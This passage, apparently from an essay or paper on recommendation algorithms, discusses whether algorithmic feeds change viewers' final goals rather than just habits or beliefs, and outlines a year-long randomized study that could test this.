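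Even if the change were found to be in the viewer, it could be, for example, a new habit, a new belief or a new final goal. The outcomes measured in these experiments can't distinguish between these. Opinions and goals can change independently in viewers, as they can in people who post, so a survey of political opinions would not detect that someone had come to want quarrels for their own sake. Hours of use can't settle the question either, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they can rise whether or not viewers benefit. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether viewers were glad they had stayed up.

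To test whether recommendation changes people's final goals, a study would need to assign them to different feeds for a year or more, then reset their profiles and follow lists. Researchers could see whether people from the algorithmic feed chose in advance to see more quarrels, or sought out more of them off the platform, than the others did. Some might do so only because they believed quarrels kept them well informed, so researchers would also need to show any who had learned nothing that this was the case, and see whether they still asked for more.
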